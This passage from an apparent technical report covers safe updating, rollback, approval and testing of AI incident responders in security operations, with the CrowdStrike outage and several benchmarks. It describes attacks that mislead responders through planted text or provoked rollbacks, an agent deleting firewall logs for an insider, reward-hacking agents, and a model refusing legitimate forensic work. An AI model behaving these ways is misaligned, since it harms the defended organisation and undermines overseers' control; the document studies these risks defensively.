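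A replay cannot show what an intruder would have done after a different response. If the old version isolated a server after ten minutes and the new one waits for more evidence, the logs contain no record of the attacker using the extra time. A simulated network can fill some of this gap. The new version can also run in shadow mode, where it reads live telemetry and records the actions it proposes while the old version continues to handle incidents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends such trials, with stricter release rules for tools that can do more damage.

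The new version needs its own attack tests, because an update that improves ordinary investigations may also make the responder easier to deceive. A small test can miss a rare weakness, so passing the old attack tests is a minimum requirement. Signing is the last step, and the signature should cover a list of every part of the responder: the model, prompts, rules, permissions and gate policy. A hosted model can be listed only by the version name its provider reports.

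### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

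The update was a set of detection rules for CrowdStrike's endpoint software, which the company calls a sensor. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's preliminary review (2024) explained that the company released new sensor software in stages and that customers could stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules went out through a faster channel without those stages.

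CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a new kind of rule for attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs exchange data. The definition file for these rules listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch stayed hidden for five months because every rule in testing and early use had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never read the missing input. CrowdStrike's automated tests, which used 12 fixed cases, and a separate stress test both passed. Several rules of the new kind then worked normally on customers' machines.

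On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had approved both because it relied on the definition file, which specified 21 inputs. The sensor supplied only 20, so when it tried to use the rules, it read past the end of its input list into memory it should not have accessed. The code had no check to stop this, and Windows crashed.

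CrowdStrike could have prevented the outage by comparing the two numbers when it built the sensor, testing each field with a specific value, or making the sensor reject a request for a missing input. Each of these safeguards depends on someone anticipating that kind of mistake. A staged release would have worked even if nobody had anticipated the mistake, because the first few Windows machines to use the new rule would have crashed before the rest received the rule.

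VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the faulty release was available for 78 minutes. Recovery took much longer, because many machines crashed each time they restarted and could not download the corrected file. By 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* states that Linux and macOS machines were unaffected because they did not use the file.

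CrowdStrike points out that these rules were separate from its AI models. The failure is still relevant to AI responders, because a small change in one part exposed an old mismatch in another. A responder's tests can also fail much as the validator did. If the responder's gate and replay test use the same incorrect asset register, the test will approve an action against a machine that the register has mislabelled.

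### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike added the missing check on the sensor's list of inputs on 25 July and a comparison of the two numbers two days later. It also began testing every field without wildcards, and now runs each new rule through the sensor's own interpreter before release. Rules that pass go to a small group of machines and then to successively larger groups, with time in each group to look for crashes or a jump in false alarms. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code and processes.

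CrowdStrike's own account, *One Year Later* (2025), describes further changes. Sensors on Windows and macOS can detect repeated crashes and switch themselves to a safe mode. Customers can put test systems, workstations and critical machines on different update schedules, or hold a machine at a particular version of the rules. Holding a version delays new protection as well as faulty updates.

Microsoft has tightened its rules for makers of security software through version 3.0 of its partner programme, the Microsoft Virus Initiative. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), members must release updates to successive groups of Windows machines and monitor each release for harm. They must also test their incident response procedures. CrowdStrike said in the same announcement that it had met all the new standards.

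In *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, published by CRN, another trade publication, a Microsoft vice president said that a vendor that fails the requirements can't be a partner. He told CRN in a separate interview that dozens of vendors had complied and others were still working on it. Outsiders have few ways to check this because Microsoft requires members to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some vendors publish their own accounts, such as WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR*, which describes four release channels, the blocking of versions that fail a test, and an installer that restores the old version if an upgrade goes wrong.

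The published rules cover updates to Windows machines. If a vendor changes a responder's prompt or model in its own cloud, it may not send any update to those machines, so the rules would presumably not cover the change. A customer who wants the same protection for such changes would have to ask for it in the contract. Legal duties may add requirements.

Microsoft has also been giving security products a way to work outside the kernel, so that a fault is less likely to crash the machine. The Windows endpoint security platform, which lets them do this, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release their first products for it in the last quarter of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to release its first in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's own Defender is due in preview.

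The move out of the kernel will take time and probably won't be complete. CrowdStrike describes the new platform as an addition to its kernel-level protection. Experts interviewed by CIO Dive warn that software outside the kernel may react too slowly to a short-lived malicious process and is easier for malware to tamper with. Leaving the kernel also won't stop a working responder from isolating the wrong server.

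A simpler precaution is to limit what a fast update can change. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes two update channels for Defender. Monthly software updates can change kernel components and are tested for weeks before a gradual release. Detection updates are also released in stages and can arrive several times a day, but they can only change parts that run outside the kernel. A SOC could similarly use a fast channel for new detection rules and a slow one for anything that gives its responder more power to act.

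### How many machines and how long to wait

Suppose an update contains a fault that affects a share q of machines. If the SOC first installs it on n machines chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them shows the fault is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects 0.1% of machines, testing an update on 3,000 machines has about a 95% chance of revealing it. Microsoft suggests pilot groups of about 10 to 500 machines for Defender updates, depending on the size of the organisation. The chance of finding this fault would be 1% with 10 machines and 39% with 500. But a fault that affects every machine, like CrowdStrike's, would show up on the first machine updated.

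The formula assumes that the test group resembles the rest of the network. If the fault affects only an old payment application, testing 3,000 office laptops will not reveal it. Microsoft's first groups include millions of internal devices, but a customer still needs a pilot group to catch problems with its own mix of software. The formula also assumes that the fault appears during the test period and that someone notices it.

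Testing an update on a small group of machines first leaves the rest without the new protection while they wait. Suppose a company has 100,000 machines, each crash costs $1,000 per machine, and one update in 200 would crash every machine. Releasing updates to all machines at once would then cost an average of $500,000 per update, and even a small test group would prevent nearly all of that loss. If another one in 200 updates would crash 0.1% of machines, those crashes would cost only $500 per update on average, of which a test group of 3,000 machines would prevent at most about $475.

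| | Routine update | Update against a current attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions the update would prevent, at $180,000 each | One every three years | Ten a day |
| Cost of delay | About $164 a day | $75,000 an hour |
| Longest wait worth making to catch the rare fault | Almost 3 days | 23 seconds |
| Longest wait worth making to catch the universal fault | More than 8 years | Between 6 and 7 hours |

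A crash that affects every machine usually appears within minutes, so nobody would wait eight years. An emergency therefore justifies a shorter test but rarely justifies skipping it. The company in this example should try the urgent update on a small, varied group of machines for perhaps half an hour and then release it widely, accepting the risk of a rare fault.

A faster release is easiest to justify when attackers are already exploiting the weakness, the update stops the attack in a replay, and no temporary measure would work. Microsoft advises putting less valuable machines in the earlier release groups, but in an attack on web servers, those servers may need the update first. The SOC can start with a few that have working backups.

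A responder's bad judgments are harder to count than its crashes. Suppose an update makes it miss 10% of real intrusions. Testers would need 29 intrusions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, which means about 58,000 alerts at the earlier example's rate of five intrusions per 10,000. Even then, the missed intrusion would look like an ordinary closed case unless someone checked it again. Staged rollout can therefore catch a responder that breaks things, but replay, imitation attacks and rechecks of closed cases are better at catching one that has started to miss attacks.

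During the rollout, staff should monitor crashes along with measures such as the number of machines isolated per hour, the share of actions that people reverse, the share of alerts closed, and failed or badly formatted reports. They should set limits on these measures before release, when they have less reason to explain away a bad result. If a limit is crossed, the system should automatically stop the rollout and alert staff.

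### Emergency changes

Addington recommends treating gate policies like software, with numbered versions, review by a colleague and a replay of archived cases before release. When a change is too urgent to wait for retraining or a full replay, he allows temporary rules that expire automatically and are reviewed afterwards. He hasn't yet measured how much work this process takes or how well it performs under pressure.

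In the React2Shell example, an emergency rule might stop web server processes from starting a download tool. The SOC would apply the rule only to public web servers that run the vulnerable software, and would not let it take any other action. The SOC could first run the rule for ten minutes in a mode that records matches without blocking anything. If the rule matches the company's own maintenance scripts, staff can correct it before it causes an outage.

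The gate would delete the rule after, say, 72 hours. Automatic expiry keeps a rushed decision from becoming permanent, but it can remove protection while the attack continues. The person responsible should get a warning well before the deadline and have to give a reason for any extension. Where possible, the tested permanent fix should be in place before the rule expires.

Staff also need to be able to remove the rule even if it causes the worst plausible fault. A rule that blocks network traffic could cut off the connection they planned to use to remove it, much as the machines crashed by CrowdStrike's faulty update could not download the corrected file. Before release, someone should install the rule on a test machine, simulate the fault and check that the rule can be removed through a separate connection or by a local timer.

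An urgent change that widens the responder's powers deserves more suspicion than one that narrows them, because an attacker may create the emergency to get a dangerous permission approved. For example, the attacker could plant a false report that the responder needs access to the login system. Reviewers should then determine whether the emergency was real, whether the rule worked, whom it harmed and which test to add to the regular set.

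### Rolling back without reopening the door

Rollback means returning to the last version or system state known to work. It is often the quickest way to end an outage. But "known to work" usually means that the old version ran reliably. It may still contain a security flaw that the new version fixed. By then the flaw may be public, and attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit it.

An attacker can also try to provoke a rollback. In one case, Pasquini and colleagues' attack persuaded an agent to make a harmful repair by returning to a version with a known security hole. A signature check would not stop this, because the vendor signed the old version too. The update system therefore needs a minimum version number or a list of versions it must never reinstall, and the responder must not be able to change either.

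If the last stable version is on that list, staff can go back to a later one, switch off only the faulty feature, or release a small correction. This is easier if vendors ship security fixes separately from new features. When the old version is the only one that works, the SOC can restore it behind temporary protection, such as a firewall rule that blocks the known attack. Microsoft advises caution when rolling back a large group of machines, and staff should roll back a small group first when time allows.

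Trained models raise the same problem, though it is harder to see. An old set of weights may miss recent attacks or contain a backdoor that retraining was meant to remove. Restoring only the weights can also create an untested combination, such as an old model with a prompt written for its successor. Staff should also restore the prompts, rules, permissions and gate policy that went with the old model, unless one of those contains a known flaw.

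After rolling back a faulty version, staff still have to find and correct the lasting changes it made and the notes it saved, as they would after a compromise. They can trace these using the version number in each action's record. With a hosted model, there may be no old version to return to, so the SOC should test a replacement before the provider's retirement date.

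## Who approves changes and who answers for them

An update often passes through several companies before it reaches the network it affects. A model developer trains the language model, and a security vendor builds the responder around it. A managed-service provider may then run the responder for customers without their own SOC. The organisation being defended owns the machines that the responder isolates. Any of the four can change how the responder behaves without the others noticing.

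### Dividing the responsibility

A sensible starting point is to make each party answer for what it controls.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, version names and retirement dates | Telling vendors accurately what has changed |
| Security vendor | The choice of model, the prompts and the default settings | Whether the combination it releases works |
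| Managed-service provider | Daily supervision and action after hours | Staying within the authority the customer gave it |
| Organisation defended | Permissions, the asset register and the list of critical machines | The powers it grants and the accuracy of its records |

Sometimes the fault clearly lies with one party. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a bug that Microsoft confirmed in February 2026. Its Copilot Chat assistant had summarised confidential emails for weeks, despite policies and labels that customers had set to prevent this. No customer could have found the coding error by checking its own settings. But a vendor can hardly be expected to know that a customer's asset register lists a domain controller as an ordinary server.

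Responsibility is harder to divide when a provider manages the service, because the customer may assume that the provider has done something it hasn't. For example, disabling an account blocks new logins but may leave the attacker's open session running, so the FBI's guide for defenders, *Countershift 01*, suggests asking whether the provider ends those sessions too. It also suggests asking what the service blocks by itself, what it only reports, and what it will never do without approval.

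Managed-service providers can also spread mistakes to their customers. In one compromise the FBI describes, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments through a single supplier. A bad change to a responder that customers share could spread just as widely.

### What the official guidance asks for

Several governments have published advice on AI agents, and all the guidance in this part is voluntary. The most detailed is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May.

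The agencies ask organisations to define in policy who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. They recommend widening an agent's autonomy in phases, keeping a way to restore its earlier behaviour, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should never change its own privileges.

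The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Letting a responder isolate a payment server does not fit that description. The Australian Signals Directorate was more encouraging about cyber defence in its July 2026 notice, published after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It said that agents could greatly strengthen defenders, and advised starting with lower-risk uses and adding autonomy as confidence grows. An organisation could follow both documents by letting its responder investigate and propose actions. Neither specifies how much evidence would justify letting it contain machines automatically.

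*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST (the US standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA, deals with agents that exceed their instructions. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. It recommends a written policy for responding to defined scenarios, software to enforce that policy, and a way for outsiders to report harm. Later practices cover coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government.

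The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. If planted text or a backdoor caused the action, they treat the agent as instructed, so the event falls outside the definition. Because SOC staff may need days to find out whether a log entry misled the responder, they should cut off the responder in the same way in either case and classify the incident later.

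Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. That seems a little harsh, since the practices do cover affected parties. But they rely on the organisation whose agent caused the harm to come forward, and victims can't enforce voluntary advice. A responder may harm a supplier by blocking its address, and that supplier may have no contract with anyone who runs the responder.

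*AI Data Security*, general guidance that CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published in May 2025, recommends tracking where training data came from. It also recommends digitally signing the original data and having anyone who later revises it sign the revision. The signatures would identify who added a false label, though they would not reveal that the label was false.

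NIST's general incident-response guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3, treats response as part of managing cybersecurity risk across the whole organisation. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, says the guide is for incident response teams in every organisation. The *Cyber AI Profile*, which NIST first released as a preliminary draft, applies NIST's wider cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attackers who use AI.

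### Who may approve which change

Organisations have to settle some approvals before an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) responds to numerous US intrusions in which attackers used AI agents to work faster. CISA advises each organisation to name the people who may carry out containment actions it has already approved and tested.

The FBI recommends giving the on-call analyst a written list of permitted actions, such as disabling an account. It says the person with authority over an essential service should decide on any action that could interrupt it. That person should write down in advance when they would take the service offline, for example if data theft is in progress, and name someone to decide if they can't be reached.

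The same approach works for changes to the responder itself. The official guidance does not assign these decisions to particular jobs, but an organisation could divide them as follows.

| Change | Who approves it | May one person decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | SOC lead, after a separate tester signs the results | No |
| Wider permission | SOC lead and the owner of the affected systems | No |
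| Ending human approval for an action | SOC lead and the person who owns the risk | No |
| Narrow emergency rule that expires | On-call lead, with a second person's review the next day | Yes |
| Emergency rule that could stop an essential service | On-call lead and the service owner or named deputy | No |
| Suspending the responder | Any on-call analyst, who must alert the SOC lead at once | Yes |

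A second approver protects against a stolen account as well as an honest mistake. But both approvers need to look at evidence that the responder didn't write, because a false summary can mislead them both if it's all they read.

*Careful Adoption* suggests that several agents could jointly approve moderate-risk actions, with a person added for high-risk ones. Joint approval by agents offers little protection if they all use the same model and read the same logs, because they may make the same mistake.

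Whether a change counts as "wider" should depend on what an attacker would gain from it. Adding an address to a list of trusted sites gives an intruder a safe route out of the network, even though it may look cautious because it reduces what the responder can block. Turning off a detection rule has a similar effect. Both changes need approval from two people, except when the rule is causing an outage and a tested replacement is ready.

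The person requesting a change also needs the authority to request it. *Careful Adoption* describes a scenario in which an agent installs security patches and can write to most files. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider has permission. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. For a responder, someone other than the requester should give that approval.

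### Records that make a change reviewable

A reviewer who was not present should be able to work out what changed, why someone allowed it, and what effect it had. This requires six kinds of record.

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Version | One number covering the model, prompts, rules, permissions and gate policy, plus the version it replaced |
| Data sources | The origin of the training examples, labels and saved notes, and who revised them |
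| Test results | The cases used, every changed outcome and any failure that staff accepted |
| Approver | Who asked, who approved, when, and what evidence they saw |
| Permissions | What the responder could do before and after the change |
| Actions taken | Each action, its target, the evidence cited, the version in use and any reversal |

The first and last rows need to have the same version number. *Careful Adoption* describes a failure in which several agents each make part of a decision and keep separate logs, so nobody can tell which one caused the error. An emergency change also needs a stated reason, an expiry time and the result of the later review.

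The agencies warn that full logs of agents' reasoning are large and repetitive. A SOC could therefore keep these logs for a limited time and the six records above for much longer.

The FBI advises keeping login and administrative logs for at least 90 days. Ninety days is too short for reviewing slow intrusions, since most of the espionage Mandiant investigated went undiscovered for longer. Change records are small, so an organisation can keep each one for as long as any note, label or rule from the version it describes remains in use.

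### What EU law requires

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the EU's rules, written for human operators and static software, fit autonomous agents badly. But parts of those rules bind the companies that make responders.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. They must generally provide security updates free and, where technically feasible, separately from new features. This could let a SOC install an urgent fix before it has tested a new model. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, manufacturers must turn them on by default but let users postpone them or opt out.

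When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident affecting the product's security, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

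A model that has become worse at judging alerts may not trigger any of these reports, because the loss of accuracy may be neither an exploited vulnerability nor a severe incident. The Act also may not cover a general-purpose model that another company develops and hosts. It covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, but only if the manufacturer designed the software or had it developed under its responsibility.

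The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies. Recital 55, which helps courts interpret the Act, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A responder that only defends networks therefore normally falls outside this category. One that also controls pumps might fall within it, and one that scores employees' behaviour to find malicious insiders could qualify as high-risk under a separate heading for monitoring workers.

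According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July amendment postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI. For the listed uses, including infrastructure and employment, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

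The AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date documentation for companies that build on them. The documentation would help a vendor assess a new version, but the Act does not give the vendor's customers a right to advance notice.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation 2022/2554, sets stricter duties for banks and insurers. It mentions automatic isolation of affected systems as one way to contain an attack, and it requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems. A supplementary regulation, 2024/1774, requires the staff who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out. A financial firm remains fully responsible for meeting these rules when it uses an outside technology provider.

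### A new model overnight

Suppose a retailer pays a managed-service provider to run a vendor's responder, which relies on a model hosted by the model's developer. At 1 a.m. the vendor moves every customer to a new version of the model without telling anyone. The new version has passed the vendor's own tests.

At 3:10 a.m. the retailer's order server begins sending a large file to an unfamiliar cloud address. The file is a backup. The retailer moved its backups to a new supplier the week before but did not update its maintenance calendar. The old model would have left the case for an analyst. The new one classifies the transfer as data theft and isolates the server, which the gate allows. The provider's night analyst reads a convincing report and leaves the server isolated. Orders stop until the retailer's staff reconnect the server at 8:40.

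The vendor bears most of the responsibility for the change, since it chose the model and the time and gave no warning. The developer published a new version but did not decide to give it control of this server. The provider may be responsible for part of the delay, depending on whether its analyst had the authority and information to reverse the action. The retailer let the responder isolate the server automatically and failed to record the new backup, which the gate could have checked. It must also answer to its own customers for the whole outage.

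The rules described above offer the retailer little help. The responder stayed within its permissions, so this is probably not a control incident as NIST, NSA and CISA define it. A wrong judgment may not be reportable under the Cyber Resilience Act either. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for certain kinds of harm, so it does not cover a company's lost sales. The retailer would have to rely mainly on its contract with the provider. The provider's claim against the vendor would depend on a second contract, and the vendor's claim against the developer on a third.

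The retailer could have prevented the outage by approving automatic isolation only for a particular version of the whole system. The gate would have compared the version in use with the approved one before each action. After the change at 1 a.m., it would have found a mismatch and allowed the responder only to propose actions. At 3:10 the night analyst would have received a request marked as coming from an untested model, and could have called the retailer's named contact.

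This could have given a real intruder extra minutes to act before a fixed playbook or a person stopped them. The check also works only if the version name is accurate, so the provider should still run a few known cases every day.

Sometimes the vendor cannot give notice of a change. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in mid-2026 a US export-control order required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for all customers. A vendor that relied on either model would have had to replace it immediately. A customer that had already approved a backup model could at least have switched to a combination that somebody had reviewed.

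The official guidance does not say who should arrange all this. *Careful Adoption* addresses its advice on operating agents to vendors and operators together, and a managed-service provider could count as either. It recommends assigning responsibility for errors clearly but does not say how to divide it. It also does not ask vendors to warn customers before replacing a model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The future work it lists includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and updating SP 800-61.

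For now, contracts have to assign these responsibilities. The retailer's contract should require the provider to give notice of any model change, share the new version's test results, and let the retailer stay on the old version for a period. It should also name who can reverse the responder's actions at night and who pays for a wrong one. The provider needs matching terms from the vendor, since it can't warn the retailer about a change it hasn't been told about. The contracts should also specify who contacts an outside company that the responder has harmed, because that company is not a party to any of them.

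## Testing and red-teaming a responder

A contract can oblige a provider to share its test results, but the customer still has to know what the tests measured. Tests need to measure separately whether the responder finds intrusions and removes them completely, whether it leaves healthy systems alone, and whether it can withstand an attacker who knows how it works. A responder can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it could stop most intrusions by isolating every machine, or avoid causing outages by never acting.

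| Test | How it works | What it can answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident replay | The responder investigates recorded logs or a copied disk | Does it find everything the attacker did? | The effects of its actions |
| Simulated network | A program imitates the machines, users and attackers | Which design does better over thousands of attacks? | Anything the program's authors omitted |
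| Cyber range | Staged attacks hit real software in an isolated network | Does it stop attacks, and what does it break? | The organisation's own users and old applications |
| Shadow mode | The responder reads live telemetry and proposes actions that nobody carries out | How often would it contain something healthy? | Most kinds of attack, because real ones are rare |
| Red-teaming | People or programs attack the responder and adjust to its defences | Can an informed attacker fool it or take it over? | Attacks the team did not think of |

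### Finding the whole intrusion

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the broadest replay test so far, tested 23 language models on the aftermath of ten attacks. Each model received a copy of the disk from a compromised cloud server and the alerts and scan results from the server's security software. It then had to report what had happened and write a cleanup plan. The researchers designed the attacks so that only 30–40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts, while the rest left only changed files and settings.

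Experts listed 280 problems across the ten servers, and three language models graded each report on whether it found them and planned a complete fix. No model found and fully dealt with every problem on any server. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, but these averages exclude one server that it refused to work on, which a malicious software package had infected. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its scores to about 71% and 59%, and the older Opus 4.6 would then lead on detection with 78.2%. A SOC should count refusals as failures, because a model that refuses provides no help during an incident.

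The models were best at finding malicious files, processes and addresses, averaging 75.4%. They did worse on persistence (58.8%), the hidden changes that let an attacker keep access after a restart or clean-up, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls the malware. Their plans also tended to stop at the obvious fix, such as ending the malicious process, and leave out replacing the leaked passwords or checking that the business service still worked. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. A responder with this weakness would close cases while the intruder could still get back in.

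Some of these results are easy to improve. The researchers gave several models a written routine from a working incident-response team. The routine contained no facts about the ten servers, but it raised Opus 4.7's score for finding persistence from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1 found less on two of the servers, probably because it stopped looking once it had covered the routine's categories.

The grading seems sound, because a human expert who checked 60 of the 280 items nearly always came within one point of the models' grades. The larger limitation is that the models only wrote plans, which nobody carried out. Also, every server was compromised, as in OpenSec's incidents, so the scores do not show what a model would do with a healthy one.

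A responder's results also depend on which logs it can read. To measure this, *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 56 intrusions from published reports as 16.4 million synthetic log records, of which fewer than 0.07% belonged to the attacks. The main tests ran 11 models on ten of the intrusions. Each investigation began with three leads, only one of which came from the attack.

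The researchers identified which attack actions the available logs could prove, then checked whether the agents had retrieved enough records to prove each one. On average, the agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of these actions and cited it in their reports for only 25.0%. With all the logs available, the newest model, GPT-6-Astra, retrieved sufficient evidence for 80.3%, whereas simply searching for the three leads retrieved enough for 16.4%. The gap between retrieving and citing matters for a responder behind an action gate, because the gate can check only the evidence the responder cites.

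The researchers then removed the network logs and kept only those from individual machines. Among the actions that each set of logs could prove, the share that the reports proved fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the new reports failed to prove 35.5% of the actions proved in the original ones, and newly proved actions offset most of that loss. In one case, the agent searched a web log that was no longer available and never found the machine's own records, which would have proved the same action. Because the comparison is between one run and another, ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the change.

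A SOC should replay incidents with the logs it actually keeps, then repeat the test with one log source missing, since an outage or an intruder may remove one. It should also compare the results action by action, just as it would compare two versions of a responder case by case.

### From simulated networks to real machines

Recorded logs can't react to a responder's actions, so testing containment requires a network that can. Simulated networks are the cheapest, and researchers have used them for most work on reinforcement-learning responders. The best-known contest using one is CAGE Challenge 2, which Kiely, Bowman and colleagues organised for Australia's defence research agency and describe in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023).

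Each defender protected a small simulated company network. At each step, it lost 0.1 points for each additional ordinary machine the attacker fully controlled and 1 for each server. It also lost 1 point each time it wiped and restored a machine, and 10 whenever the attacker disrupted the most important server. A perfect score was zero. One scripted attacker knew the network and went straight for the most important server, and another explored the network step by step. A third did nothing, to test whether the defender would act without cause. The organisers evaluated 16 entries over 1,000 games in each setting.

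The second-place entry, from a team at Apple, scored −57, compared with −3,112 for a defender that did nothing. But *Beyond CAGE*, by its designers Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), reports that its performance depended on small details of the network. When the team swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, the score fell to −172. The defender's input had a fixed position for each machine, so it had learned how to respond to each position rather than to each type of machine. Adding new routes for the attacker, which the team considers a more realistic change, made the score only about 25% worse.

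Wolk and colleagues also tested defenders against an unfamiliar attacker, a version of the exploring attacker altered to waste moves on machines it already controlled. Simple defenders did better against it, but five of the team's six trained defenders did worse, by 11% to 65%.

Later designs cope better with changes to the network. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test of transfer so far. Its agents received a description of the network as types of machine and the connections between them. They were trained in a simulator and then moved to a cyber range with 37 virtual machines, simulated staff and an automated attacker. The agents could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. Over 134 two-hour runs, removing a few machines beforehand made no significant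 difference.

False alerts were a much bigger problem. The table shows each defence's average penalty while the simulated staff were at work. The penalty combines the machines the attacker took over and those the defender disabled, so lower is better.

| Defender | Attacker that explores widely | Attacker that heads for the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 |
| Learned agent, trained with false alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
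| No defence | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rules | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned agent, trained without false alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |

The better learned agent beat the fixed rules against both attackers, but against the direct attacker, total harm was twice as high as with no defence. Of that total of 5,812, the agent caused 4,157 itself by disabling machines, mostly in response to ordinary staff activity. If the agent behaved the same way, the attack would have to be about 3.4 times as harmful before the agent was worth having.

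Training with false alerts clearly helped, since the agent trained without them did far worse. But the training used a false-alert rate of 1%, while the rate in the range was 3.3% with staff present, so more realistic training might help further. The human operators were much better at ignoring false alerts, but there were only five of them, and against the direct attacker even they did no better than no defence. The ranking also depends on the scoring, which penalised disabled machines heavily.

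Another approach is to train in a running network from the start. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) did this in three days with eight machines and cut losses to about half those of two standard methods. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which agents trained in CAGE's simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on matching real machines. Attack agents also do worse outside their original simulator. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026), their win rate fell from 60.5% in that simulator to 45.2% in another. A good simulator score therefore justifies testing a responder in a range, but not deploying it. The attackers in *FOE-Dreamer* also followed fixed scripts, so its results don't cover attackers who learn from the defender.

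### The UK programme

Britain's Ministry of Defence paid for a more complete evaluation process in its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which ran for four years until March 2025. QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* describes how Frazer-Nash led the development of the agents, while QinetiQ built the test environments and judged the results. Other organisations could copy this division of work. Developers who test their own agent can easily tune it to the test without meaning to.

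In the programme's main demonstration, the evaluators compared agents in a simulator called PrimAITE and moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic range that modelled a military communications network. They scored each agent by whether the network's users could still do their jobs, because a count of blocked attacks would not reveal a defence that had stopped the users' work. QinetiQ lists the comparisons:

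- the network with neither an attack nor a defender, as a baseline
- the damage that the attacks caused
- how well the agent restored the network after an attack
- any harm the agent did when there was no attack
- how well the agent coped with different scenarios

Checking whether a responder does harm when there is no attack is especially useful, because it operates in that condition most of the time. The evaluators also found that the simulator and the range were set up differently, and concluded that more varied training could make the agents more robust. QinetiQ's public summary gives no scores, so the programme is better evidence for the evaluation method than for the agents.

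Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* describes a tool from the same programme that identifies agents whose average reward rises during training although they are not learning to do the task. Such agents look successful because their score measures the wrong thing. The programme also made its tests more realistic. In one project, which Frazer-Nash (2024) presented on a conference poster, the defender acted through a commercial endpoint tool and the attacker used Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack kit. The team then evaluated the defender on network layouts that were not used in its training. In the programme's last months, Accenture was still preparing the first test with human attackers.

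### Running beside the live team

Shadow mode is the best test of whether a responder would harm healthy systems, because it exposes the responder to the organisation's real staff, software and odd habits. Staff compare each proposed action with what they later learned about the case, and count how often the responder would have contained something legitimate.

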